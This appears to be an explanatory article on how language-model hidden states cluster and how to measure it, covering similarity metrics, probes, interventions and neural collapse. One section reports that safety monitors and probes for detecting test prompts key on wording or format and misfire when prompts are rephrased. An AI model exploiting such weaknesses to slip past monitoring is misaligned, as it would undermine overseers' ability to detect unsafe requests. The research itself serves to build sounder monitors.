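# Do language models group inputs by tokens, meaning, task or output? The evidence from internal representations

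## What it means for a model's internal states to cluster

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. It turns each piece of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Researchers can record the vectors at any point and compare them across prompts. Prompts form a cluster when their vectors are closer to one another than to those of other prompts. This work is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs.

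The members of a cluster presumably have something in common, which could be their words, their meaning, the kind of operation the prompt calls for, or the word that should come next. In ordinary text, these properties go together. Two questions about the opposite of "hot" usually share some words, a meaning, an operation and an answer, so finding their vectors close together does little to show which of these explains the cluster. Distinguishing the explanations requires prompts designed to separate these properties.

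### From prompt to next token

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens (whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and looks up a starting vector for each, its embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest as a running sum. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of GPT-3 and most language models since, takes in the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. The running sum at a token position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that position's hidden state:

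hidden state after layer ℓ = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

A layer has two parts. Attention takes information from one token's residual stream and adds it to a later token's stream, while a small feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. The vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. A hidden state can therefore hold traces of the original word alongside information computed in much later layers, so more than one of the explanations above can be true of the same vector.

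Many tokens are only fragments of words, so the layers have to put the words together. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this assembly in Llama2-7B to layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments and the MLP combines it with the embedding of the last one. Some attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) also transform the information they carry. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads, in models of various sizes, that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south".

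In models of this type, a position can't use information from later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from that position. Many studies therefore use the last-token state to represent the entire prompt, which *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) calls a common starting point.

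The prediction itself is one more matrix multiplication. The unembedding matrix holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. In the notation of *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), where f(x) is the final-layer state for prompt x and g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, the probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

with the sum running over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The dot product f(x) · g(y) is the token's score, or logit. For a prompt that ends "the opposite of hot is", a competent model has to arrive at a final state whose dot product with the vector for "cold" beats that of nearly everything else.

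Researchers must specify a layer and token position before they can answer whether a model's hidden states cluster by meaning, because the choice affects the result. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested text embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 standard tasks, and in nearly every task some middle layer beat the last one. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers. Models still worked well after changes to middle layers but failed badly after changes to the first, which suggests that layers at different depths have different functions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging the states across a model's generated tokens captures the content of the input better than using the state at any one of them.

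### Four groupings and five prompts

Take five short prompts, each with the word that should follow:

- "The opposite of hot is" (cold)
- "The opposite of big is" (small)
- "The word for hot in Spanish is" (caliente)
- "Winter weather is" (cold)
- "An antonym for hot is" (cold)

All five inputs end in "is", so at the last position they start from the same embedding, apart from any information about position. Any differences that appear there later must come from the earlier words through attention.

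If states group by tokens, prompts with more words in common have more similar states. If they group by meaning, prompts that say or ask the same thing have similar states, even in different words. If they group by task, prompts that call for the same operation, here "give the antonym", have similar states whatever the input. If they group by output, prompts that lead to the same next token have similar states. The table shows what each pair of prompts shares, and so which pairs should be close under each hypothesis.

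| Pair | Tokens (words in common) | Same meaning? | Same task? | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposite of hot / opposite of big | 4 | no | yes | no |
| opposite of hot / hot in Spanish | 3 | topic only | no | no |
| opposite of hot / winter weather is | 1 | topic only | no | yes |
| opposite of hot / antonym for hot | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| opposite of big / hot in Spanish | 2 | no | no | no |
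| opposite of big / winter weather is | 1 | no | no | no |
| opposite of big / antonym for hot | 1 | no | yes | no |
| hot in Spanish / winter weather is | 1 | topic only | no | no |
| hot in Spanish / antonym for hot | 3 | topic only | no | no |
| winter weather is / antonym for hot | 1 | topic only | no | yes |

The reworded pair, "opposite of hot" and "antonym for hot", looks like the natural test of meaning, but it is nearly useless for telling meaning from its rivals, because task and output predict closeness as well. Other rows do better in combination. "Winter weather is" has one word and the topic of temperature in common with both "antonym for hot" and "hot in Spanish", and shares a task with neither; only "antonym for hot" leads to the same word. If that pair is the closer one, output is the likely reason. Likewise, grouping by task predicts that "opposite of big" lies closer to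 "antonym for hot" than to "winter weather is". For tokens, the comparison to make is whether "opposite of big" lies closer to "opposite of hot" than to "antonym for hot", since all three ask for an antonym. (Single pairs differ in other ways too, such as length, so real experiments average over many prompts.)

The labels are less precise than the table suggests. "Meaning" can refer to the exact question or just the topic. A task can be defined narrowly or broadly, and if antonyms and translations both count as "vocabulary questions", three of the "no" entries in the task column become "yes". "Output" can refer to the single most likely token or to the whole distribution. For example, "the opposite of hot is" and "winter weather is" have the same most likely next word, "cold", but their distributions differ. "Cold" is almost the only good continuation of the first prompt, while the second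 could just as well continue with "harsh" or "here".

The same separations are possible with less artificial material. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrites the names and spacing in computer code, which changes the tokens but not what the program does. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generates 1,600 grid puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from examples. It scores the same hidden states against four labels: the layout of the grid, the objects the rule selects, the action it performs on them, and the broader concept behind the puzzle. For example, one puzzle recolors lines inside a container and another deletes pixels between two lines. Both involve containment but they use different actions, so they should be neighbors if the states cluster by concept, but not if they cluster by action.

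### Distance, readability and use

"The model represents the task" can mean at least three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. It can mean that the task accounts for most of the distance between the model's internal states, that someone could recover the task from those states, or that the model's output depends on the part of the state that encodes the task.

To study distance, researchers compute how similar the hidden states are, using one of several measures, and check which label best predicts the similarities. To test whether a property can be read from the states, they usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from them. To test whether the model uses the property, they intervene on the states. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state in one run with a state from another run and observe how the output changes. In steering,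 they add a chosen vector to the hidden states during a run to change the output.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the distances between a network's internal states can mislead about what else the network has learned. A small network was trained to classify its inputs by two independent features, one simple (a linear function of the input) and one complicated. It got both right on held-out data, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the states and the complicated one about 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation shows clean clusters for the simple feature and no visible trace of the complicated one. The order of learning is part of the cause, since training on the complicated feature first narrows the gap. The network is far smaller than a language model, but the paper reports similar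 biases in transformers.

For the five prompts, this means the states could cluster by shared words while a minor component, too small to show up in the overall distances, encodes "antonym" and determines the answer. Conversely, a probe may recover a property that later layers ignore, because information persists in the residual stream whether or not anything uses it. Mondorf and colleagues call their result correlational and say they have not established that the models rely on the structure they found. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from the philosophy of neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation if one can reliably decode the expected content from it and if intervening on it changes behavior in the expected way.

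An intervention can also distinguish hypotheses that distances between states can't. Suppose a researcher takes the last-token state of "The opposite of big is" from some layer and patches it into a run on "The word for hot in Spanish is". If the model answers "small", the patched state carried the answer, or everything needed to produce it. If it answers "cold", the state carried only the task, and the model applied it to the "hot" still present at an earlier position. A vector with this property is called a task vector. If the model still answers "caliente", patching the state at that layer wasn't enough to change the output.

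### Why it matters which grouping holds

Interpretability researchers build tools using hidden states from a limited set of prompts. One such tool is a monitor, a probe that runs alongside a deployed model and flags inputs such as unsafe requests. If the hidden states in the training set group by wording, the probe may learn to detect wording rather than unsafe requests, and the problem may go unnoticed until users phrase their requests differently.

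*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found this problem in probes meant to tell, from the last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The layer-24 probe appeared nearly perfect when trained in the standard way, on benchmark questions and chat messages. But when chat messages were rewritten as benchmark-style questions, the probe labeled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without the rigid template had almost no effect. When the training data included both purposes in each format, so that format no longer predicted the label, the error fell to 7.2%. That figure may understate the error, because the held-out prompts came from the same four collections as the training data, and the probe could have learned to recognize the collections.

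The wording of a prompt also affects directions computed without a trained classifier. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) framed identical task texts either as a test or as ordinary use, and computed the difference between the two average states. Six framings of each kind gave 36 such directions per model, across ten models. Noël compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At interior layers, with states averaged over the prompt's tokens, directions from the same pair of framings but different task texts had a similarity of 0.9995. For directions from different pairs of framings, the similarity was 0.37, or 0.35 with last-token states. Noël estimates that a component common to all the framings accounts for about 27% of the variance, but a study that uses a single framing cannot separate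 that component from the rest.

Whether a probe works on new inputs can depend on the layer and token position it reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained a probe to detect which instruction a prompt contained, then tested it on wordings it had never seen. At layers 24 and 32, the probe ranked prompts almost perfectly for every new wording, but below those layers, what it had learned was specific to the wording. *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical noise. It finds that a typo sharply rotates the hidden state at the affected token, and that this effect fades within a handful of positions. A probe that reads only the affected token therefore fails, but it can recover by reading a few tokens later.

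A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors also does not show that they affect the output differently. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. This does not mean steering is robust to wording. Braun cites earlier work in which steering vectors transferred poorly when the prompts changed, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector's effect depends on the prompt template, dataset and layer, among other things.

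## How states from different prompts are compared, and what can mislead

How researchers compare hidden states partly determines whether the states appear to group by tokens, meaning, task or output. Some choices of method can reverse the result, as an example with four made-up states can show.

### Cosine similarity and centering

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors u and v and ignores their lengths:

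cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Hidden states tend to share a large common component, so even unrelated ones point in roughly the same direction. Researchers can remove that component by centering, which means comparing u − μ with v − μ, where μ is the mean state over all the prompts.

Suppose four prompts produce these two-dimensional states, whose mean is (10, 0):

| Prompt | Task | State | Centered state |
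|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The opposite of hot is" | antonym | (13, 2) | (3, 2) |
| B: "The Spanish for hot is" | translation | (7, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| C: "Give an antonym: big" | antonym | (13, −2) | (3, −2) |
| D: "Give a translation: big" | translation | (7, −2) | (−3, −2) |

A and B have three words in common, C and D have two, and no other pair has any. Before centering, the cosine is 95/95.75 = 0.99 for A and B and 165/173 = 0.95 for A and C. Each state's nearest neighbor is the one that shares its words, so the states group by tokens. After centering, the cosine is −5/13 = −0.38 for A and B and 5/13 = 0.38 for A and C, so the states group by task.

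The reversal happens because the task difference lies along the direction that all four states share, so it mostly changes the length of a raw vector, which cosine ignores. The token difference changes the angle. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance doesn't depend on centering, and it puts A closer to C (4) than to B (6).

Centering isn't always the right choice, because the mean depends on which prompts are in the set. Adding prompts can change the similarity of two that were already there. Researchers also sometimes standardize the states, which means centering them and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Here the standard deviations are 3 and 2, so the states become (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and both cosines are 0. The same four states can therefore group by tokens, by task or by neither, depending on the preprocessing.

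### Scoring a set of labels

One way to score a grouping is to let an algorithm find clusters without seeing the labels. K-means starts with k points as cluster centers, assigns each state to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its states, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend on the starting points, so researchers run it from many. With k = 2, the best solution groups the four states by task, but if the centers start at (10, 2) and (10, −2), the algorithm keeps the token grouping because each state is already nearest to the center for its token. Scaling the raw states to length 1 beforehand, a common step, would make the token grouping the best solution.

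The clusters then need a comparison with the labels. One version of the F1 score works on pairs of prompts. Precision P is the share of same-cluster pairs that have the same label, recall R is the share of same-label pairs that land in the same cluster, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The Rand index (RI) is the share of all pairs on which clusters and labels agree, either by putting both prompts together or by keeping them apart. With many small groups, most pairs are apart in both by chance, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected from random clusters of the same sizes:

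ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

Zero is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same correction to the mutual information I, which measures how much knowing a prompt's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. With H for the entropy of each grouping,

AMI = (I − expected I) / (average of the two H − expected I)

Correcting for chance can matter a lot. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* compares k-means clusters of Qwen3-14B's states for image captions with clusters of the images themselves. For states at the last generated token, the ARI was 0.006, about what chance would give. Normalized mutual information, which isn't corrected for chance, was 0.130.

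Other scores skip the clustering step and take the labels as given. For the silhouette score, let a be a state's average distance to the other states with its label, and b its average distance to the nearest group with a different label. The state scores (b − a) / max(a, b), and the average over all states is the silhouette. The between-group share of variance compares how far the group means μ_g lie from the overall mean with how far the individual states x_i do, where n_g is the number of states in group g:

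share = Σ n_g ‖μ_g − μ‖² / Σ ‖x_i − μ‖²

Separation probability is simpler to interpret. It is how often a randomly chosen prompt is closer to a random prompt with the same label than to a random one with a different label, and chance is 50%. The score depends only on the order of the distances, so it makes no assumption about the number or shape of the clusters.

### Comparing tables of similarities

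Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses every pair at once. The researcher writes down the similarity S(i, j) for each pair of prompts and a second table H(i, j) that a hypothesis predicts, for instance 1 for pairs with the same task and 0 for the rest. The score is the correlation between the two tables:

r = corr(S(i, j), H(i, j)), over all pairs i < j

H can also be graded, which suits a property like the number of words in common. For the four states above, the measures give these results:

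| Measure | Tokens | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of same-label pairs, raw | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Average cosine of same-label pairs, centered | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Separation probability, raw cosine | 100% | 25% |
| Separation probability, centered cosine | 50% | 100% |
| RSA correlation, raw cosine | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| RSA correlation, centered cosine | −0.06 | 0.90 |
| Silhouette, Euclidean distance | −0.07 | 0.39 |
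| Between-group share of variance | 31% | 69% |

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors for the same prompts, such as two layers or two models. Let K hold the dot products between all pairs of prompts in one set and L those in the other, and let K′ and L′ be the same tables after subtracting row and column means. Then

CKA = Σ K′(i, j) L′(i, j) / √(Σ K′(i, j)² · Σ L′(i, j)²)

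This version gives scores that are too high when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few prompts, as is usual with language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle*, adding random noise to the states or shuffling the image-caption pairs raised the score, although neither adds real correspondence. A debiased version drops each prompt's similarity with itself and adjusts the means to match. Another check counts how many of a prompt's k nearest neighbors are the same in both sets, but this tests only local structure.

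### Similar inputs and confounded labels

Hidden states can be similar simply because the inputs were similar, so an RSA correlation needs a baseline. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) included several baselines when they compared models' word associations with their hidden states. They gave eight instruction-tuned models 5,000 English nouns as cues in two association tasks. In forced choice, the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16, and in free association it produced five words itself. The researchers treated two cues as similar if they drew similar responses, then correlated these similarities with the centered cosine similarities of the hidden states at the cue words' tokens.

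Averaged over models, layers and four kinds of prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The baseline for general word similarity was 0.20, using FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. But free association did better than FastText on nearest neighbors, sharing 18% of each word's five nearest neighbors with the hidden states, compared with 15% for FastText.

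The average similarity table of the other seven models was a much stronger baseline, at 0.74. In a regression tested on held-out words, this table and the lexical baselines together explained 56.9% of the variance in a model's hidden-state similarities, and adding the model's behavior raised that to 58.7%. Without centering, the figures were 49.3% and 50.3%, so centering nearly doubled the apparent contribution of behavior, though that contribution stayed small. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is correlational.

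For whole prompts, the matching baseline is a table of word overlap or the similarity of the prompts' averaged static word vectors. But no baseline can help if two labels overlap completely. If every antonym prompt uses one template and every translation prompt another, task and template are the same label, and the data can't be used to separate their effects. Devbunova's probe for test prompts had this problem with question format. Answer format causes it too. If one task calls for "yes" or "no" and another for a number, states near the output may separate by type of answer.

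### Reading a state through the unembedding

The logit lens converts a single state into a prediction, without comparing states from different prompts. The researcher takes the hidden state from a middle layer, applies the model's final normalization step, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, as if the state were the last layer's output. This gives every vocabulary token a score. For "The opposite of hot is", the researcher can track the score of "cold" through the layers and see where it becomes the highest. Applying the lens to many prompts shows whether states that are close together at some layer also favor the same next token there.

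Failing to recover "cold" from a middle layer with the lens is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode it. Training fits the unembedding to final-layer states only, so a middle layer may encode "cold" in directions that later layers still have to convert. Cosine similarity can also be a poor guide to the prediction. Ignoring normalization, whether the lens ranks "cold" above "caliente" depends on h · (g(cold) − g(caliente)), where g gives a token's unembedding vector. Two states can differ enough along this one direction, out of thousands, to change the answer with little effect on their cosine similarity.

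### Layer and token position

Which layer appears best depends on what the researcher fed the model and which token positions they read. In the text-embedding tests by Skean and colleagues, using a middle layer instead of the last improved results by 2% to 16% on average. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* confirms the advantage of middle layers for prompt tokens but finds that late layers do well for tokens the model generates, and does not establish why. In the word-association study, Schiekiera and colleagues got the best match with forced choice at about 30% of the network's depth when the word appeared in a prompt that asked about it. When they averaged the word's states over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match was at about 72%.

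Averaging over tokens can have an equally large effect. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* gave Qwen3-14B image captions with an instruction to imagine the scene, and had it generate 128 tokens for each. The paper used debiased CKA to compare the language model's final-layer states with an image model's vectors for the pictures. The average over generated tokens scored 0.41, against 0.29 for the best single token. Averaging over the prompt's tokens gave only 0.18, no better than a single token near the end of the prompt, probably because the states at early positions contain no information from later text.

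In the study's k-means results, the generated text matched the image clusters better than the caption did with averaged states (ARI of 0.095 against 0.040), but worse with last-token states (0.006 against 0.045). One plausible reason is that generation stopped at 128 tokens, even mid-sentence, so the last state may mostly concern the next word.

Averaging the states over all positions, rather than using only the last token's state, should push the result toward grouping by tokens, because the average includes the embedding of every word in the prompt.

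### A few dimensions can decide the similarity

A dot product is a sum over dimensions, so dimension i contributes u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) to the cosine. In the four-state example, the first dimension contributes 91 of the 95 in the dot product of A and B. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured these contributions for random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, early models with 768 dimensions. Three dimensions contributed 97% of the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer, and one dimension contributed over 99% in layer 11 of XLNet.

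These "rogue dimensions" also determined which pairs looked similar, whereas a large constant value would only add the same amount to every similarity. When one dimension was removed from XLNet's last layer, similarities computed from the other 767 accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the original ones. Yet at least GPT-2 and XLNet hardly used these dimensions, since setting them to zero in the last layer barely changed the predictions. The dimensions' values depended heavily on whether the token was a period or came first in the input.

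Centering helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions had a large mean and also varied enormously. Standardizing worked better. It brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT, and it removed an apparent loss of word meaning in the last layers. Replacing each state's values with their ranks also helped, though often less.

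The particular dimensions are specific to those four models, so a study of a newer model has to repeat the check. Standardizing can also mislead, because it gives every dimension equal weight, including any that vary little and carry mostly noise. This is why it turned a grouping by task into a tie in the four-state example. Before discounting a dominant dimension, a researcher can set it to zero and see whether the output changes.

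### Simple features take up more of the variance

Even if no single dimension dominates, distances may mislead about what a network computes. The small network described earlier, in which a simple feature took up far more of the variance than a complicated one, comes from Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. The network received 32 binary digits. The simple feature was the value of one digit, and the complicated one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. To measure each feature's share, the researchers predicted the hidden state φ(x) from the feature's value f(x) with a linear regression W:

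R² = 1 − average of ‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖² / ‖φ(x)‖²

Here φ(x) is the state after centering, and the regression was tested on inputs not used to fit it. For a yes-or-no feature, this is close to the between-group share of variance defined above.

The two features were equally important to the network's output, since each determined one of its two answers. An intervention confirmed that the network used both. The researchers took the difference between the states predicted with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped every answer about that feature and didn't change the other answers, except after very large changes along the complicated feature's direction. Flipping the answers took a smaller change for the complicated feature than for the other one.

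The gap arises partly from learning order and partly because a network can compute whether a sum is odd or even through several different intermediate patterns, which spreads the variance over more dimensions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the complicated feature first and counted all patterns of its four input digits.

RSA has the same problem. Two networks trained on the same complicated features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple ones, whether similarity was measured by cosine or Euclidean distance. Two-dimensional plots do even worse. When the researchers kept only the two main directions of variation, accuracy on the complicated feature fell to chance, and it stayed there until they kept at least four. A t-SNE plot, which places states near their closest neighbors, did somewhat better with one simple feature but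 also obscured the complicated feature when there were several simple ones. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP, which works on a similar principle, reliably preserves the distances between clusters, and the settings can change how many clusters appear.

The bias doesn't always favor simpler features. Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to classify strings of nested brackets. Nesting depth took up the most variance in the final layer of the encoder (the part of the model that reads the input), but the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, took up the most near the output. In another experiment, features with many possible answers took up more variance near the output than yes-or-no features. Rare features took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

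If language models behave similarly, distances in early layers may overstate grouping by tokens, because the presence of a word is a very simple feature. Distances near the output may overstate grouping by output, because the next token has as many possible values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Both are extrapolations from small networks with a handful of features, and the encoder result is a reason not to treat them as a rule.

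A different metric won't necessarily fix this. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that ignoring variance creates another bias, since many components of a state are noise. Interventions help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based tools, and a strong intervention on one feature can hide the effects of others. They recommend starting from behavior, by listing everything the system can do and then looking for whatever in the states accounts for each ability. They also note that the simple features researchers do find are real and affect the output. A visible cluster is therefore good evidence that the states encode its label, but the absence of a cluster is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property.

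### Controls for a convincing study

- Cross the labels in the prompt set. Each task should appear with several wordings and each wording with several tasks, and some prompts should share an answer without sharing a task. Answer format and prompt length need the same treatment.
- Run the same measure on the input, using word overlap, static word vectors or the embedding layer. What counts is how far the hidden states go beyond that baseline.
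- Score rival labels on the same states, as Mondorf and colleagues did with their grid puzzles.
- Estimate chance by shuffling labels. Prompts from one template resemble each other, so the shuffle should move whole templates where the label applies to them. Pairs of prompts aren't independent data points either, which makes ordinary significance tests on RSA correlations too optimistic.
- Report results for raw, centered and standardized states, along with the share of the similarity that comes from the largest few dimensions.
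- Show every layer, and both last-token and averaged states. If the headline result comes from the best layer, choose that layer on different prompts from the ones used to report it.
- Use a global measure such as RSA together with a local one such as nearest neighbors. Plots can illustrate a result but shouldn't be the evidence for it.
- Test on wordings and formats that played no part in the analysis. Probes need further controls of their own.
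- Intervene before claiming that the model uses a property. The comparison should include a random change of the same size, and the intervention should also target components with little variance, since those are the ones that clustering misses.

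## Why next-token training should group contexts by their continuations

The way a language model turns its last state into a prediction produces some grouping by output, whatever the earlier layers do. Training on next-token prediction can add more grouping, though theorists disagree about which contexts it groups together. A context is the text before the predicted token, and its continuations are the tokens that follow it in the training data.

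### Equal predictions imply equal final states

As before, f(x) is the final state, here taken after the last normalization step, and g(y) is a token's unembedding vector. Suppose two contexts x and x′ give every token the same probability. Taking logarithms of the two predictions and subtracting gives

(f(x) − f(x′)) · g(y) = c, for every token y

The constant c comes from the two normalizing sums, so it doesn't depend on y. Subtracting the average unembedding vector ḡ from each g(y) removes it:

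(f(x) − f(x′)) · (g(y) − ḡ) = 0, for every token y

The difference between the two states is therefore orthogonal to every centered unembedding vector. If those vectors span the whole space (the centered unembedding matrix has full column rank), only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so f(x) = f(x′). Spanning d dimensions requires at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 easily meets this minimum, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions.

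Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "cold", "harsh" and "small", with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), whose average is zero. If two states differ by (u, v), their logits for the three tokens differ by u, v and −u − v. If the states also give the same probabilities, these three differences must be equal. Since they add up to zero, each is zero and the states are identical.

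Agreement on the most likely token forces much less. Here are three possible states in the same vocabulary:

| Context | State | cold | harsh | small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The opposite of hot is" | (3, −1) | 98% | 2% | under 1% |
| "Winter weather is" | (1, 0.9) | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| "Desert conditions are" | (0.9, 1) | 46% | 51% | 3% |

The first two contexts have the same top token, but their states are 2.76 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.49. The second and third have different top tokens, but their states are only 0.14 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

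Grouping by predicted distribution in the final layer is therefore partly built into the architecture. Finding it there is only weak evidence of the same grouping in earlier layers, because the last few layers could bring together states that were far apart until then. For example, the model could predict "cold" for two contexts through unrelated computations. Even in the final layer, the result applies to the normalized states, which can still differ in length before normalization.

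If the centered unembedding vectors span the space of final states, changing the final state in any direction changes the prediction. The final state can then retain information about the prompt's wording only if that information changes some probabilities, though these may belong to tokens the model would almost never produce.

### Nearly equal predictions are a weaker constraint

Different prompts almost never produce identical distributions, so in practice the question is whether similar distributions imply similar states. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)). It weights each token by its probability under p, so differences on unlikely tokens hardly count.

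The states can still differ a great deal because of those tokens. In the three-token vocabulary, the states (10, 0) and (10, −10) both give "cold" a probability of 99.995%. Almost all of the remainder goes to "harsh" in one case and to "small" in the other. The KL divergence between the two predictions is only about 0.0005, but the states are 45 degrees apart.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about pairs of models. If two models give the same probabilities for every input and their vectors span the space, then one invertible matrix A converts the final states of one into those of the other, so f(x) = A f′(x). A small KL divergence between the models does not guarantee this linear relationship.

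Their proof uses a counterexample. In the first model, the unembedding vectors all have length ρ, and each state is closest in angle to the vector of its top token. The second model swaps the unembedding vectors among the tokens and moves each group of states along with its token's vector. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability for each input on the same token, so the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero. But for some swaps, no linear map converts the first model's states into the second's.

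Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar states in trained networks that classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, about equally well. They define another distance between distributions that does guarantee similar states when it is small. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had distributions that were closer by this distance, and their states were more similar.

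The theorem compares two models, but it also matters for clusters within one. Identical predictions don't determine the matrix A, which can change the angles between states. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every state in the table by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 leaves all the predictions the same, but raises the cosine between "The opposite of hot is" and "Winter weather is" from 0.49 to 0.99. A model's predictions therefore determine which final states coincide, but not how similar the others look. If two models agree only approximately, they may also differ in which output groups are neighbors.

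### Neural collapse

Training can push states together further than the algebra requires. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a pattern in image classifiers that they called neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies its training images correctly, and it has four parts:

- **NC1:** the final states of all images in a class converge on the class mean.
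- **NC2:** the class means, after centering, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With C classes, every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), so three classes form an equilateral triangle.
- **NC3:** each class's weight vector, the counterpart of an unembedding vector, points the same way as the class mean.
- **NC4:** the network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the state.

A language model is also a classifier, with one class per token. Under NC1, every context followed by "cold" would have the same final state, so the model would group contexts purely by output. But Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models violate all the usual conditions for neural collapse. Tokens far outnumber dimensions, which makes exact NC2 impossible, and some tokens are far more common than others. Identical contexts can have different next tokens, and training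 usually stops after a few passes through the data.

Wu and Papyan looked for partial collapse in 230 models trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had hidden sizes from 64 to 1,024, between 1 and 12 layers, and at most 205 million parameters. The researchers took the final-layer state at each position and sorted the states by the token that came next in the text, which gave 29,233 classes. Let μ_c be the mean state of token c's class and σ_c² the average squared distance from that mean. For each pair of tokens, their measure of NC1 was

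(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2 ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²) × 1 / ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²

A lower value means tighter or better separated classes. The average fell as models grew, more with width than with depth. Models with lower values also had lower loss on held-out stories.

Because larger models predict better, the researchers also trained 21 models with the same two-layer architecture, changing only the order of the training data. The table gives the trend with model size across the main set of models, then the correlation with held-out loss among these 21 models.

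| Property | Trend as models grow | R² with held-out loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1: tight classes | improves | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| NC2: means of equal length | improves | 0.03 | 0.4870 |
| NC2: equal angles between means | worsens | 0.22 | 0.0317 |
| Relaxed NC2: means spread evenly over a sphere | improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| NC3: means aligned with unembedding vectors | no clear trend | 0.32 | 0.0063 |
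| Relaxed NC3: all tokens equally well aligned | improves with width, worsens with depth | 0.00 | 0.9784 |
| NC4: nearest mean gives the model's choice | mostly improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

A strict correction for running seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. The results for NC3, NC4 and the relaxed form of NC2 would pass, but the result for NC1 would not.

NC1 also depends on the length of the states. Because of the extra factor at the end of the formula, doubling the length of every state would cut NC1 to a quarter without tightening the classes relative to the distances between them. Wu and Papyan report that class means do get longer in wider models, so some of the apparent tightening in the TinyStories models may come from this growth in length. Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that this version of the measure produced a false trend of two orders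 of magnitude in an earlier draft of that paper.

Abrahao also shows that the average cosine between centered class means is no evidence for NC2. These means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum, which includes every pairwise dot product, is also zero. If the means are equally long, their average cosine is therefore −1/(C − 1) however they are arranged. Only the spread of the cosines is informative, and it grew with model size in the TinyStories models.

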